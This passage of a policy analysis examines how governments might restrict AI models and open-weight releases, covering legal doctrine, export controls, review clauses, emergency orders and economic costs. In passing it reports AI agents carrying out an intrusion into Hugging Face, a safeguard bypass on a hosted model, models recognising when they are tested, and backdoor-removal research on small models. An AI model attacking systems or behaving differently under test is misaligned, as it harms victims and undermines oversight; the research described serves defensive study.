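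Some patterns in which models a rule bars will be due to chance. If a rule bars three models from a group of five Chinese and five American ones, and each model is equally likely to be barred, the chance that all three are Chinese is 5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8, or 1 in 12. That result would be a reason to re-examine the rule, but only a weak reason to accuse anyone of bias. A fair rule may also bar mostly Chinese models because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open ones.

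Anthropic's tests after the June order allow a rough version of this test with real models. The company reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had, and that every model it tried, including Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models, could write the same demonstration attack. If the rule was "suspend any model that can do what the Amazon report describes", a person working from a masked list would have suspended all of these models, whereas the government suspended two, both Anthropic's.

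One explanation is about risk. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself describes as better than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Officials may have feared that a bypass that worked on small tasks would soon work on large ones. A column for what each model can do without its safeguards would then separate Fable 5 from the rest, and the order would look much more reasonable. (Anthropic says the technique exposed no such capability, but it is hardly a neutral witness.)

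The other explanation is that the government was hostile to Anthropic. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company in February after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, and Just Security reports speculation that the government was singling it out. The masked test can't be used to determine which explanation is right, but it does identify the evidence needed. The government would have to show test results on which Fable 5 was more dangerous than the models it left alone.

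The reported White House framework does worse. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 was nearly as good as Mythos at attacking browser software. On a list that hid developers and countries, they would be two models with similar scores, one closed and one available for download. A rule about misuse would cover both, or start with the downloadable model because its release can't be undone. The framework as reported covers only Mythos, and that would still be so if GLM-5.3 were American.

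Anyone who follows the field will recognise a model with 2.8 trillion parameters even on a masked list, so whoever prepares the list should round the figures. A drafter who wants a particular result can also choose columns that produce it. For example, the parameter rule from the beginning of this section would pass if nobody asked why the list included parameter counts.

### When origin is part of the risk

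Removing developers' countries from a list of models can remove relevant evidence. Suppose two models have the same test scores, but one developer's government can secretly compel the developer to add a hidden behaviour. Testers are unlikely to find that behaviour if they haven't thought of its trigger. That developer's model is therefore riskier for a defence ministry, but the masked list would not show the difference.

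The drafter can often replace a country's name with the property that makes the country relevant. These properties could include where users' data goes, whether a government can secretly compel the developer, and whether outsiders have inspected the training data. A rule written this way covers a Chinese company that its government can secretly compel, along with any other company in the same position. Developers could also change some of these properties, for instance by opening their training process to inspection.

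If no such property can be measured, an origin rule may still be justified for narrow uses such as military software, but the drafter should say openly that the rule is based on origin. The same argument would not justify keeping the weights from the public, because a model that is unsafe for a defence ministry to use may be safe for a student.

### Bills of attainder

The US Constitution forbids bills of attainder, laws that punish a particular person or group without a trial. A law can name someone without being a bill of attainder. In *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld a law that named Richard Nixon and placed his presidential papers in government custody. To decide whether a law punishes, courts ask whether its burden resembles a historical punishment, whether it reasonably serves some other purpose, and whether Congress meant to punish.

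Congress has considerable leeway to name companies for security reasons. In 2018 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a law that barred agencies from using software from Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security firm. In 2024 the same court rejected TikTok's argument that a law banning the app unless its Chinese owner sold it was a bill of attainder. Section 1651 closely resembles the Kaspersky law and would probably survive the same challenge.

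Neutral wording also does not protect a punitive law. *Foretich v. United States* (2003) concerned a child-custody law that named nobody but set conditions so specific that only one family met them. The same appeals court struck it down because the law in effect branded the father a danger to his daughter. A parameter threshold designed to punish Moonshot would face the same objection.

The ban on bills of attainder limits legislatures, so it would probably not have helped Anthropic against a letter from an agency. An ordinary administrative lawsuit would also have been difficult, because the 2018 export law exempts decisions made under it from the usual statute on judicial review. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) recommends that Congress require disclosure and guarantee access to the courts whenever the government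 restricts a model, whatever power it uses.

### Code as speech

The argument that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights usually starts with two cases from the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government said he needed an export licence. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him two to one. It reasoned that programmers use source code, the human-readable form of a program, to express ideas. It held that the licensing rules were unconstitutional because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion and applicants no prompt review in court.

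*Bernstein* is weaker authority than its fame suggests. The judges limited their ruling and did not hold that all software is speech. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never happened.

Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to put encryption code on his website. Officials told him that he needed a licence to export it in electronic form but not in a printed book. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It sent the case back without deciding whether the licensing rules were lawful, but said that courts should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's interest in national security.

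A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit upheld an order against a website that had published a program for unlocking DVDs. The court accepted that code can be speech, but held that the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. A restriction based on worst-case tests could rely on the same distinction.

### Export controls and published technology

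American export controls mostly do not apply to published material. The Export Administration Regulations do not cover technology or software "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting it on a public website meets that condition.

The June order therefore depended on Anthropic's having kept its weights private. If the company had published them on 11 June, the Commerce Department would probably have had nothing left to control. For anyone worried about misuse this is the wrong way round. (The 2025 rule on weights also left published ones alone, and the department formally repealed it in November 2026.)

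The department has made exceptions to the exclusion before. In the 1990s the government controlled encryption software even after publication, which Bernstein and Junger challenged. Since 2020 another exception has covered files posted online that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine can use directly to make a gun. A similar exception for weights above a capability threshold would bring open release under export licensing without naming any developer, but it would also bring the free-speech question back to court.

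### What no court has decided about weights

No American court appears to have ruled on whether publishing weights is speech. Weights look more like a machine than an essay, because nobody writes them by hand or can read them as a programmer reads source code. But researchers publish weights to share their results, and others study them to learn how a model works. Even if weights are speech, *Corley* may apply better to some dangers than to others. A model that breaks into a network causes harm directly, but the harm from a model that explains how to grow a pathogen depends on what a person does with the explanation. A court could find it harder to separate function from expression in the second case.

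If publishing weights is speech, a court would have to decide whether requiring a test or licence first is a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission to speak. The Supreme Court held in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, that such a system needs quick decisions, prompt review by a judge, and a censor who bears the burden of proof. A drafter could write deadlines and court review into the rule. The third requirement is harder to meet, because a rule that makes developers prove their models safe puts that burden on the speaker.

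A foreign developer such as Moonshot could not challenge a restriction under the First Amendment, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations abroad have no rights under it. But in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign political mail, and nobody knows whether a similar right covers downloading Moonshot's K3. The Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025, but that decision may not help the government much. The Court relied mainly on the app's collection of data on some 170 million Americans, and weights running on a user's own computer send no data to their developer.

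The president's emergency economic powers do not allow him to ban imports of "informational materials", such as books and films. In 2020 two federal judges blocked restrictions on TikTok partly for this reason. If weights count as informational materials, the president could not use those powers to ban downloads of Chinese models and would have to find another law or ask Congress for one.

It is also unclear when an open-weight model counts as published for export purposes. K3's licence requires larger hosts to enter a separate agreement. The government could argue that this requirement restricts further dissemination, and Moonshot could answer that anybody can still download the file. The same dispute could arise over an American model with a similar licence, and its developer might then need an export licence for weights already on thousands of computers.

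## Reviewing, adjusting and ending the restriction

A rule about AI models can go out of date within months. President Biden's 2023 executive order defined the models of most concern partly by size, as those with tens of billions of parameters. The following April, Meta released Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was therefore too small to meet the definition. NTIA's *Recommendations* point out that it outperforms the older Llama 2 70B, which was large enough, on several benchmarks.

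A review can correct a mistake like this, but only for models that developers have not yet published.

### What irreversibility justifies

Because a wrong delay is easier to correct than a wrong release, supporters of restriction conclude that a regulator in doubt should wait, and up to a point they are right. Roughly, a wait is worthwhile if

p × q × H > c

where p is the probability that the model is dangerous, q is the chance that the wait reveals the danger in time, H is the net harm of releasing a dangerous model, and c is the cost of the delay. (The approximation holds when p is small.)

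In an example with invented numbers, a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, testing before release has a 50% chance of discovering the danger, and the harm would be $10 billion. The testing is then worth $100 million. If delay costs $20 million a month, three months of testing would cost $60 million and be worthwhile. A year would cost $240 million, which is too much because even testing that was certain to find the danger would be worth only $200 million.

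Irreversibility matters here because it makes H larger than it would be for a hosted model, which the developer can withdraw.

Under the same formula, irreversibility alone doesn't justify a delay. If nobody examines the model during the wait, q is zero and the delay achieves nothing, except perhaps to give defenders time. If people can already download an equally dangerous model, H is close to zero, and it hardly matters that the release is permanent. The argument also supports a delay rather than a permanent ban, because the benefits of each extra month have to outweigh its drawbacks.

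Delaying a release can also do permanent harm, even if the regulator later reverses its decision. A start-up that had planned to build on the model may run out of money in the meantime. If patient records leak from a hospital through a security hole that the model would have found, publishing the weights a year later won't make those records private again.

Regulators also learn less from the models they block. If they wrongly allow a model, people may eventually see the harm, but if they block a harmless one, nobody sees that releasing it would have done no harm. This was part of NTIA's case against restricting early. NTIA suggested giving researchers controlled access to models whose risks were still unclear, which would provide some of the missing evidence without a release.

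### NTIA's monitoring scheme

In 2024, NTIA proposed postponing the decision on restrictions but settling in advance how the government would make it. For each risk, officials would maintain one or more indicators, a threshold for each, and a list of possible responses. They would collect evidence, compare it with the thresholds, and then act. They would consider intervening once the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits.

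Officials would also track the lag between closed and open models, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway".

NTIA's *Appendix* works through one case, in which AI lets more people build a weapon. It uses two indicators: how much training someone needs to build the weapon with a model's help, and how easily that person can get the materials. In the grid below, W means restricting weights and access to closed models, M means restricting materials, F means security controls on fine-tuning through an API, and a dash means doing nothing. (NTIA's own numbering of the options is inconsistent, so the letters follow its worked example.)

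| Source of materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | W, M or F | W, M or F | W, M or F | M or F |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | W, M or F | W, M or F | W or M | M |
| Specialist supplier, light legal burden | W, M or F | W, M or F | W or M | – |
| Specialist supplier, heavily regulated | W | W | – | – |

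The grid replaces the word "dangerous" with two things that people can investigate, one of which can change while the model stays the same. For example, if a government starts to license a chemical that was freely on sale, a model that helps people with master's degrees could move from the second row to the fourth, where the grid recommends nothing. A review limited to new models would miss this change.

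But NTIA set no specific thresholds, saying that the template shows how a decision might work. It doesn't specify how many amateurs would have to succeed for a model to go in the "average adult" column, and most cells list more than one response without a way to choose between them. The recommendations also set no timetable.

NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks, and the administration changed before anyone had built that capacity. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, reported that the Trump administration had reversed or rewritten many of Biden's AI policies. In January 2025 it revoked the executive order that had commissioned NTIA's report. No agency appears to have published the missing thresholds. CAISI does part of the first step by testing open models and comparing them with closed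 ones. But when it published Kimi K3's hacking scores, shortly before the weights came out, officials had not agreed on a score that would make them act.

### How the FRONTIER Act reviews its thresholds

The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act requires the under secretary to review the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending at least every two years, decide whether to raise them, and publish the decision with its reasons. If the under secretary misses the deadline, the existing thresholds stay in force.

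The under secretary can only raise these thresholds, which frees companies from duties. An increase takes effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule is published, so companies spend another six months under rules that the regulator has already judged unnecessary. They don't need that time to prepare, as they normally would if a rule added duties.

Two years is also a long time between reviews, because the compute needed for a given capability could fall ninefold or more in that time.

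The under secretary's other duties would include reading every safety report, licensing the outside assessors, registering developers and advising on emergency orders, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The initial regulations and reporting channels are due within 180 days of the law's passage. With this workload, the office may well treat the threshold review as a formality.

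### Emergency orders that lapse

The bill's emergency orders expire much faster. The secretary of commerce begins with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary decides the danger is too urgent to allow it. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, and the secretary can't issue another without materially different facts.

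To continue the restriction, the secretary must issue a final order, with a written finding that sets out the evidence, while the provisional order is in force. A final order lapses after 90 days. The secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point.

The developer can ask for an expedited hearing in the department, where the secretary must justify the order, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The developer can then go to the federal district court in Washington, and after that to the appeals court. It can also apply to have the order lifted, and the secretary must answer within 14 days. Each order must state what would end it.

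These rules would have helped Anthropic in June, when the Commerce Department's letter gave no details and offered no hearing. Congress would also have received a copy of the order within three days. The public might still have learned very little. The bill requires publication of final orders, renewals and rescissions but not provisional orders, so an order that lapsed after 45 days could stay secret.

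Keeping a model's weights private for two years would take a provisional order, a final order and at least seven renewals, with eight written findings in all. This is a lot of work when the weights haven't changed, but the repeated findings make officials check whether anything else has. For example, hospitals may have patched their software, or somebody abroad may have published an equally capable model.

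If the department misses a renewal date, the developer can publish the weights the same day. A drafter could reduce this risk by keeping an order on unpublished weights in force while officials consider a timely renewal, with a limit of perhaps two weeks so that they can't stall.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has proposed that a judge should decide before the government can block a model. On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that the company had been showing lawmakers a draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster as large as those the FRONTIER Act covers. The bill covers disasters caused by biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade control but, unlike the Act, not those caused by chemical or nuclear weapons.

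The larger difference is that the Commerce Department could not suspend a model itself under Anthropic's draft bill, even after concluding that the risk was imminent. It would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could order a suspension either, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

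Under the FRONTIER Act, the order takes effect at once and the developer has to challenge it, whereas Anthropic's draft lets the developer continue until the government has persuaded a judge. Anthropic has obvious reasons to prefer this, having lost two products for nearly three weeks because of an unexplained letter. Requiring a judge's order also fits better with the Supreme Court's demand for prompt judicial review of anything that resembles a licence to speak.

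The extra days probably matter little for a hosted model, but a developer planning an open release could publish the weights before the judge rules. Congress could address this by letting the judge freeze a release within hours, before hearing from the developer, and then hold a full hearing within two weeks. Federal courts already have a similar power for other emergencies.

### The bill in December 2026

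The FRONTIER Act has not become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December. The Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may advance it without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. None of the reported changes concerns the one-way thresholds or the emergency orders.

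The present bill will expire when this Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first, so Trahan would probably have to introduce her version as a new bill. In the Senate, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a competing bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*.

### What to put in a review clause

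A review clause needs a date, and the drafter can work one out from the speed of change. If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor g each year, and the drafter will tolerate a threshold that is wrong by a factor k, the longest acceptable interval in years is

t = ln k / ln g

A drafter who will accept a threefold error can set the review interval at one year if the requirement falls threefold annually, or at about seven months if it falls sixfold. The clause should also allow an early review when something important happens, such as a foreign developer publishing a model the rule would have blocked.

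The clause should name its indicators, because the most obvious one, whether an attack has occurred, is nearly useless when attacks are rare. Suppose the chance of a major biological attack is 1% a year with the restriction and 2% without it. The chance of five years without an attack would be about 95% with the restriction and 90% without it. After five such years, supporters will say that the restriction worked and opponents will say that it was unnecessary, but the lack of attacks will be weak evidence for either claim. Reviewers should look at earlier stages on the path to harm. They could measure how well amateurs do at harmless laboratory tasks with the best downloadable model, how many DNA suppliers screen their orders, and how many blocked models now have an available equivalent.

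One body must be responsible for the review and have enough staff to do it. It should preferably be separate from the office that refuses releases, because officials are usually reluctant to report that their own refusals served no purpose.

That body needs the power to both raise and lower the threshold. NTIA noted that cheaper training could be a reason for either change. A broader rule would cover small models that have become dangerous, but a government might only be able to enforce a narrower one once thousands of people can train such models. If the law can grant only one of these powers, the power to tighten, which the FRONTIER Act omits, is preferable because released weights cannot be recalled.

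With 180 days' notice of a stricter threshold, developers could publish their weights before it takes effect. A stricter threshold should therefore apply immediately to unpublished weights, even if the paperwork comes later. This is hard on a developer who has just spent a lot of money training a model under the old threshold, which is a good reason to offer that developer a quick hearing.

A developer also needs a way to appeal against a refusal. Some appeals will dispute the test. Others will be based on outside events, such as another company publishing an equally capable model, so that withholding this one no longer prevents anything. The FRONTIER Act's 14-day limit for answering an application would suit the second kind well. The weights have to stay private during the appeal, because publishing them would make its outcome irrelevant.

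Almost nobody provides a way to object to an approval. If a health agency thinks the regulator has missed something, its objection can help only before the weights are published, so a short delay between approval and publication would be worthwhile.

### When nobody carries out the review

The clause must also specify what happens if the date passes without a review. The restriction can either end unless somebody renews it (expiry by default) or stay in force until somebody repeals it (continuation by default).

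The transparency and audit duties in the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026 would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The summary of the later FRONTIER Act from Trahan's office mentions no such date, so the law would presumably continue unless Congress ended it, although the emergency orders under it expire.

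If the restriction has an expiry date, its supporters must come back with evidence to renew it. Without one, a pointless rule can survive for decades because the people who would benefit from its repeal are scattered or don't know what they are missing.

An expiry date also depends on the legislature acting on time, which legislatures often fail to do even when most members agree. Since 1993, the US Congress had repeatedly renewed the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) temporary power to auction radio spectrum. Hardly anyone wanted the auctions to end, but lawmakers disagreed about related questions, including the military's use of certain frequencies, and the power lapsed on 9 March 2023. T-Mobile had already paid about $300 million for licences that the FCC then believed it could not issue, and Congress had to pass a special law to release them. More than a year after the lapse,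 senators were still trying to restore the general power with bills such as *To reauthorize the spectrum auction authority of the Federal Communications Commission* (US Senate, 2024). Congress restored it in July 2025.

The lapse was expensive but mostly repairable, since the FCC could auction in 2026 the frequencies it had failed to auction in 2024. If a restriction on open release lapsed for two years because of an unrelated dispute, every developer with a blocked model could publish it in the meantime, and some might plan releases around the expiry date. Congress could later restore the restriction, but it could not undo those releases.

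Expiry is probably the better default for most models, because an accidental lapse in the restriction would pose little danger. But a lapse could be disastrous if it covered one of the few models that might help cause a pandemic.

A drafter could choose a default between the two, in which a missed review leaves the restriction in place but automatically raises its threshold to the level of the best model that anyone can already download. Developers could then release models no more capable than that one without waiting for a vote, but a missed deadline would not permit the release of anything more capable. Someone would still have to test the available models, and an agency that had failed to carry out its review might fail at this too. The law could therefore let a developer commission an accredited laboratory to compare its model with those already available, and release the weights if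 the regulator did not dispute the result within a month.

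## What a restriction would cost

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends partly on its cost, c, for which the examples so far have used invented figures. Some real figures exist, but the largest ones in circulation are for the value of all open-weight models. A rule that delays a few of the most capable models leaves the rest available for download, so its cost is only what people lose by using the next best alternative until the delay ends.

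| Loss | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Higher prices | What the delayed model's users would pay for the cheapest adequate substitute |
| Lost products | Products that developers drop or postpone, and what customers would have paid for them |
| Lost research | Studies that need this model's weights and can't use an older or smaller model |
| Weaker private or offline use | What organisations do if they can't send their data to a hosted model |
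| Market concentration | Suppliers' market shares and prices before and after the rule |
| Weaker defence | How long defenders take to respond with the tools they have left |

Economists have made real progress only on prices.

### What open models save their users

The most detailed study uses data from the model-routing service OpenRouter. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, collected prices and usage for each model from May to September 2025 and matched them with benchmark scores. (Frank Nagle works at MIT and also at the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.)

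Closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and about 96% of the revenue. The usage-weighted average price of a million tokens was $1.86 on closed models and $0.23 on open ones, 87% less. Open models still scored about 90% as high as closed models on a test of graduate-level science. In the first half of 2025, they took an average of 13 weeks to match the best closed model on that test, down from 27 weeks a year earlier.

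Nagle and Yue estimate that users of closed models could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching to open ones. For each closed model, they looked for an open one that was both cheaper and better on a benchmark, and calculated the savings. These came to about 70% of spending, which they applied to an estimated market of $35.1 billion. Customers were not making these savings, although the open models were already available. A ban would therefore only take away the chance to make them later, though a lobbyist could easily present the full $24.8 billion as its cost.

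Nagle and Yue also estimated how much more users would spend if open models vanished. If each user moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, spending would rise by 1.0% to 3.5% of the market's revenue, or $350 million to $1.23 billion a year. The increase is small partly because few people used open models and partly because some closed models were cheap too.

This estimate is closer to the cost of banning every open model, but usage has changed a great deal since it was made. Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* puts the share for all open models at 69.1%. If open models' share of tokens rose from 21% to 69% and nothing else changed, the loss would be roughly $1.2 billion to $4.1 billion a year. That may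 overstate the loss for the wider market, because OpenRouter handles only around 1% of it and attracts people who like trying different models.

The calculation also leaves out the benefits of copies that people run on their own machines, of fine-tuned models, and of what other developers learn from published weights. Nagle and Yue think these benefits may be worth more than the ones they measured.

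### Pressure on the prices of closed models

The reverse calculation assumes that closed models would cost the same if open ones disappeared, but they might well cost more. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that open models limit what closed providers can charge because customers could switch to them, even if none do. If losing open models let closed developers raise prices by 10%, for example, their customers would pay about $3.4 billion more at the 2025 market's size, assuming they bought as much as before. That is nearly three times the top of Nagle and Yue's range.

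Most of that money would go from customers to AI companies, so a government that cares about the whole economy shouldn't count all of it as a loss. It should count the work that people stop doing because the price has gone up.

The evidence that open models cause price cuts is weak. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) compiled 62 price records from 2020 to 2026 and found that prices began falling faster around May 2024. DeepSeek released an open model that month at $0.14 per million input tokens, but OpenAI also launched GPT-4o at a sixth of GPT-4's original price, so the timing can't separate the effect of open models from that of competition among closed ones. Du also found almost no steady fall in the prices of the most expensive models, which suggests that cheap open models put little pressure on those prices.

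A restriction on publishing weights would not necessarily remove a model from the market. Moonshot could have kept K3's weights private and still sold access through its own API, but customers would have lost the competition among companies hosting the model. Nagle and Yue found 16 companies offering DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5. Five providers sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, though the correlation was weak.

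### The cost of delaying a few models

Kimi K3 is a good test case because a narrow rule might have covered it. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares the cost of running the same benchmarks on K3 and its rivals. This is more informative than the price per token because K3 used about twice as many tokens as the typical model.

| Model | Weights | Cost of running the benchmarks |
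|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $640 |

Opus 4.8 scored about as well as K3. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher, and the two cheapest models somewhat lower.

Suppose a company spends $100,000 a month on Opus 4.8 and could do the same work with K3 for $65,000. A rule that delays K3 by eight months costs that company $280,000. A company whose work GLM-5.2 can handle loses nothing, because GLM-5.2 is cheaper than K3 and already available. A company that needs Fable 5 also loses nothing, because it would not have switched to K3. The loss falls on customers whose tasks are too hard for GLM-5.2 but not for K3, and who can tolerate K3 being the slowest model in the table.

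A standing rule costs more than this example suggests, because customers lose money for as long as it lasts. If it delays every leading open model by eight months, the best model anyone can download is always the one that would have been available eight months earlier. If foreign developers ignore the rule, customers lose much less because they can still download those developers' models, but the rule also achieves much less for the same reason.

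### Lost products and local use

Brookings, an American think tank, argues that open weights lead to more products because anyone can build software that adapts an open model to a particular task. Its example of such software is Claude Code, which Anthropic built to turn its closed models into a programming tool. The argument is somewhat overstated, since outside companies also build products on closed models through APIs. But with the weights, they can change the model itself, and no supplier can cut them off. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a theoretical study, treats openness as lowering the cost of adapting a model, but a regulator would need data to know by how much.

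Such data are hard to collect because researchers can't observe products that were never built. Companies that use open models mainly to save money are easier to study. TechCentral.ie reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek to cut costs. A rule that delayed DeepSeek's next model would leave Lindy with the current one.

Countries with few AI chips may depend on open models more than Lindy does. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, and AI chips in 30 of them. An institution elsewhere can either download an open model and adapt it to local needs or send its data abroad. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, warns that restrictions would deepen dependence on foreign services and push people towards providers that nobody supervises.

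This is a strong objection to restricting all open models, but a weaker one to restricting only the largest. Gomes is thinking of smaller models that run on ordinary servers, whereas K3 needs at least nine expensive chips. A rule covering only the largest models would mainly affect hospitals, banks and ministries that have their own data centres and can't send their data elsewhere. Smaller users would be affected later, because developers often make small models by distilling large ones.

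### Safety research without the weights

Some safety research is impossible through an API. Interpretability researchers, for instance, study the calculations inside a model, so they need its weights. Tse and colleagues list such research among the benefits of openness, along with letting outsiders repeat experiments and check developers' claims, but they do not estimate how much research depends on open weights, and nobody else appears to have done so. A government could record which of a year's published safety papers used open weights, how large the models were, and whether an older model would have been enough.

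Much useful work needs only small models. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on a half-billion-parameter model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger. Researchers found an adjustment to the model's internal activity that almost stopped the behaviour. They then translated the adjustment for two larger models, of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and the trigger's success rate in them fell from nearly 100% to under 5%. Another team transferred similar adjustments from models of 1 or 3 billion parameters to one of 8 billion. Each experiment cost less than $80 in computing.

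A rule that covered only the most capable models would not have stopped either experiment. But K3 is 350 times larger than the largest model these researchers transferred an adjustment to, and it is unclear whether the method works at that scale. Some behaviour worth studying, such as recognising when it is being tested, may also appear only in very capable models.

Upadhyay and colleagues at the company Martian propose a way to recover some of this research. Any laboratory that releases a leading model would also have to publish the weights of a small "analog", with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, within one to three months. The laboratory would train the analog on the same data and then distil the large model into it. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, including $70,053 for the initial training.

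That estimate looks much too low. It includes 5,700 chip-hours for the initial training. On chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second and 40% utilisation, that is about 8 × 10^21 operations, enough to train the model on roughly 170 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training the analog on that much data, as the proposal requires, would cost about $6 million. This is a small amount for a laboratory that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on one model, but not for an efficient developer like DeepSeek.

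An analog might also pick up some of the dangerous abilities of the model it imitates, and it could run on an ordinary gaming computer. Upadhyay and colleagues would require a security evaluation before release, which should include a worst-case test. The controlled access that NTIA suggested would be more useful than an analog for research that needs the full model.

### Hugging Face's defence in July 2026

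Defenders may also need a capable model quickly. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the July attackers used a malicious dataset to run code on the company's machines, stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The attackers left a log of more than 17,000 events, which Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse. The company says the agents did in hours what would usually take days.

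Hugging Face's team first tried leading models through commercial APIs. The investigation required sending them real attack commands and exploit code, which the providers' safeguards blocked because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Fortune (2026), the models that refused were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. OpenAI, whose models had carried out the attack, confirms that Hugging Face was already using open models to respond when the two companies made contact.

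The case shows that safeguards on hosted models can obstruct a real defence, and that an open model can do the work instead. A single case can't show how often this happens, and this one doesn't show that Hugging Face needed GLM-5.2 in particular, since an older open model might have read the logs just as well. Hugging Face, which has an interest in open models because it hosts them, wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

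Providers could instead approve trusted defenders in advance and give them closed models with fewer refusals. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, says companies should not treat such an exception process as a fallback, and advises them to test a capable open model before they need one.

GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, according to Elcomsoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face*, less than four weeks before the attack. CAISI thought it was probably the most capable open model at the time, so a narrow rule could have covered it. A 30-day waiting period would have kept it from Hugging Face until 16 July, the day the company published its account. Hugging Face would have lost whatever advantage GLM-5.2 had over the next best open model at analysing the logs. Someone could still measure that advantage by giving both models the same logs.

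### What testing and audits cost

Ordinary tests are cheap, as the benchmark costs in Taboga's comparison show. A worst-case test costs far more, because matching the attacker that OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss requires a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

Reliable figures for complete tests and audits are scarce, so the prices here are invented. Suppose a worst-case test costs $3 million, including staff:

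| Cost of training the model | Test as a share of training cost |
|---|---|
| $300 million | 1% |
| $5.6 million | 54% |
| $300,000 | 1,000% |

The middle row uses DeepSeek's reported cost for training V3, which excludes earlier research and experiments. A compute threshold at either the European or the American level would spare developers of this size, since V3 took less compute than both. A rule triggered only by capability would not spare them, because somebody has to test the model to find out whether the rule applies.

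The FRONTIER Act's annual audit is unlikely to bankrupt any developer, because it applies only to those that have spent at least $1 billion in three years. If each audit costs $2 million, three years of audits would cost at most 0.6% of that spending.

Open developers also find it harder to pass on the cost of testing. A closed developer can raise its API price slightly, but if an open developer does the same, customers can move to another host that didn't pay for the test. A licence like K3's, which charges large hosts, could recover some of the money. Governments can also pay, as Britain and the United States did when their institutes tested K3.

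The delay will hurt many developers more than the test itself. GLM-5.3 overtook K3 within weeks, so a model that waits three months in a queue for testing may be out of date by the time it is released.

### Who gains from a restriction

A restriction could leave the market to a handful of companies by imposing costs that small developers can't afford and reducing the number of open rivals. Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of each company's percentage share, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Du estimates that the score for the hosted AI market fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34% and DeepSeek's rose from nothing to 13%. Du calls this moderately concentrated, but the American antitrust agencies' 2023 guidelines classify markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

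How much open models contributed depends on what their customers would have used instead. The score would be about 2,970 if all of DeepSeek's customers had gone to OpenAI, and slightly lower than it is if they had spread out among many tiny companies.

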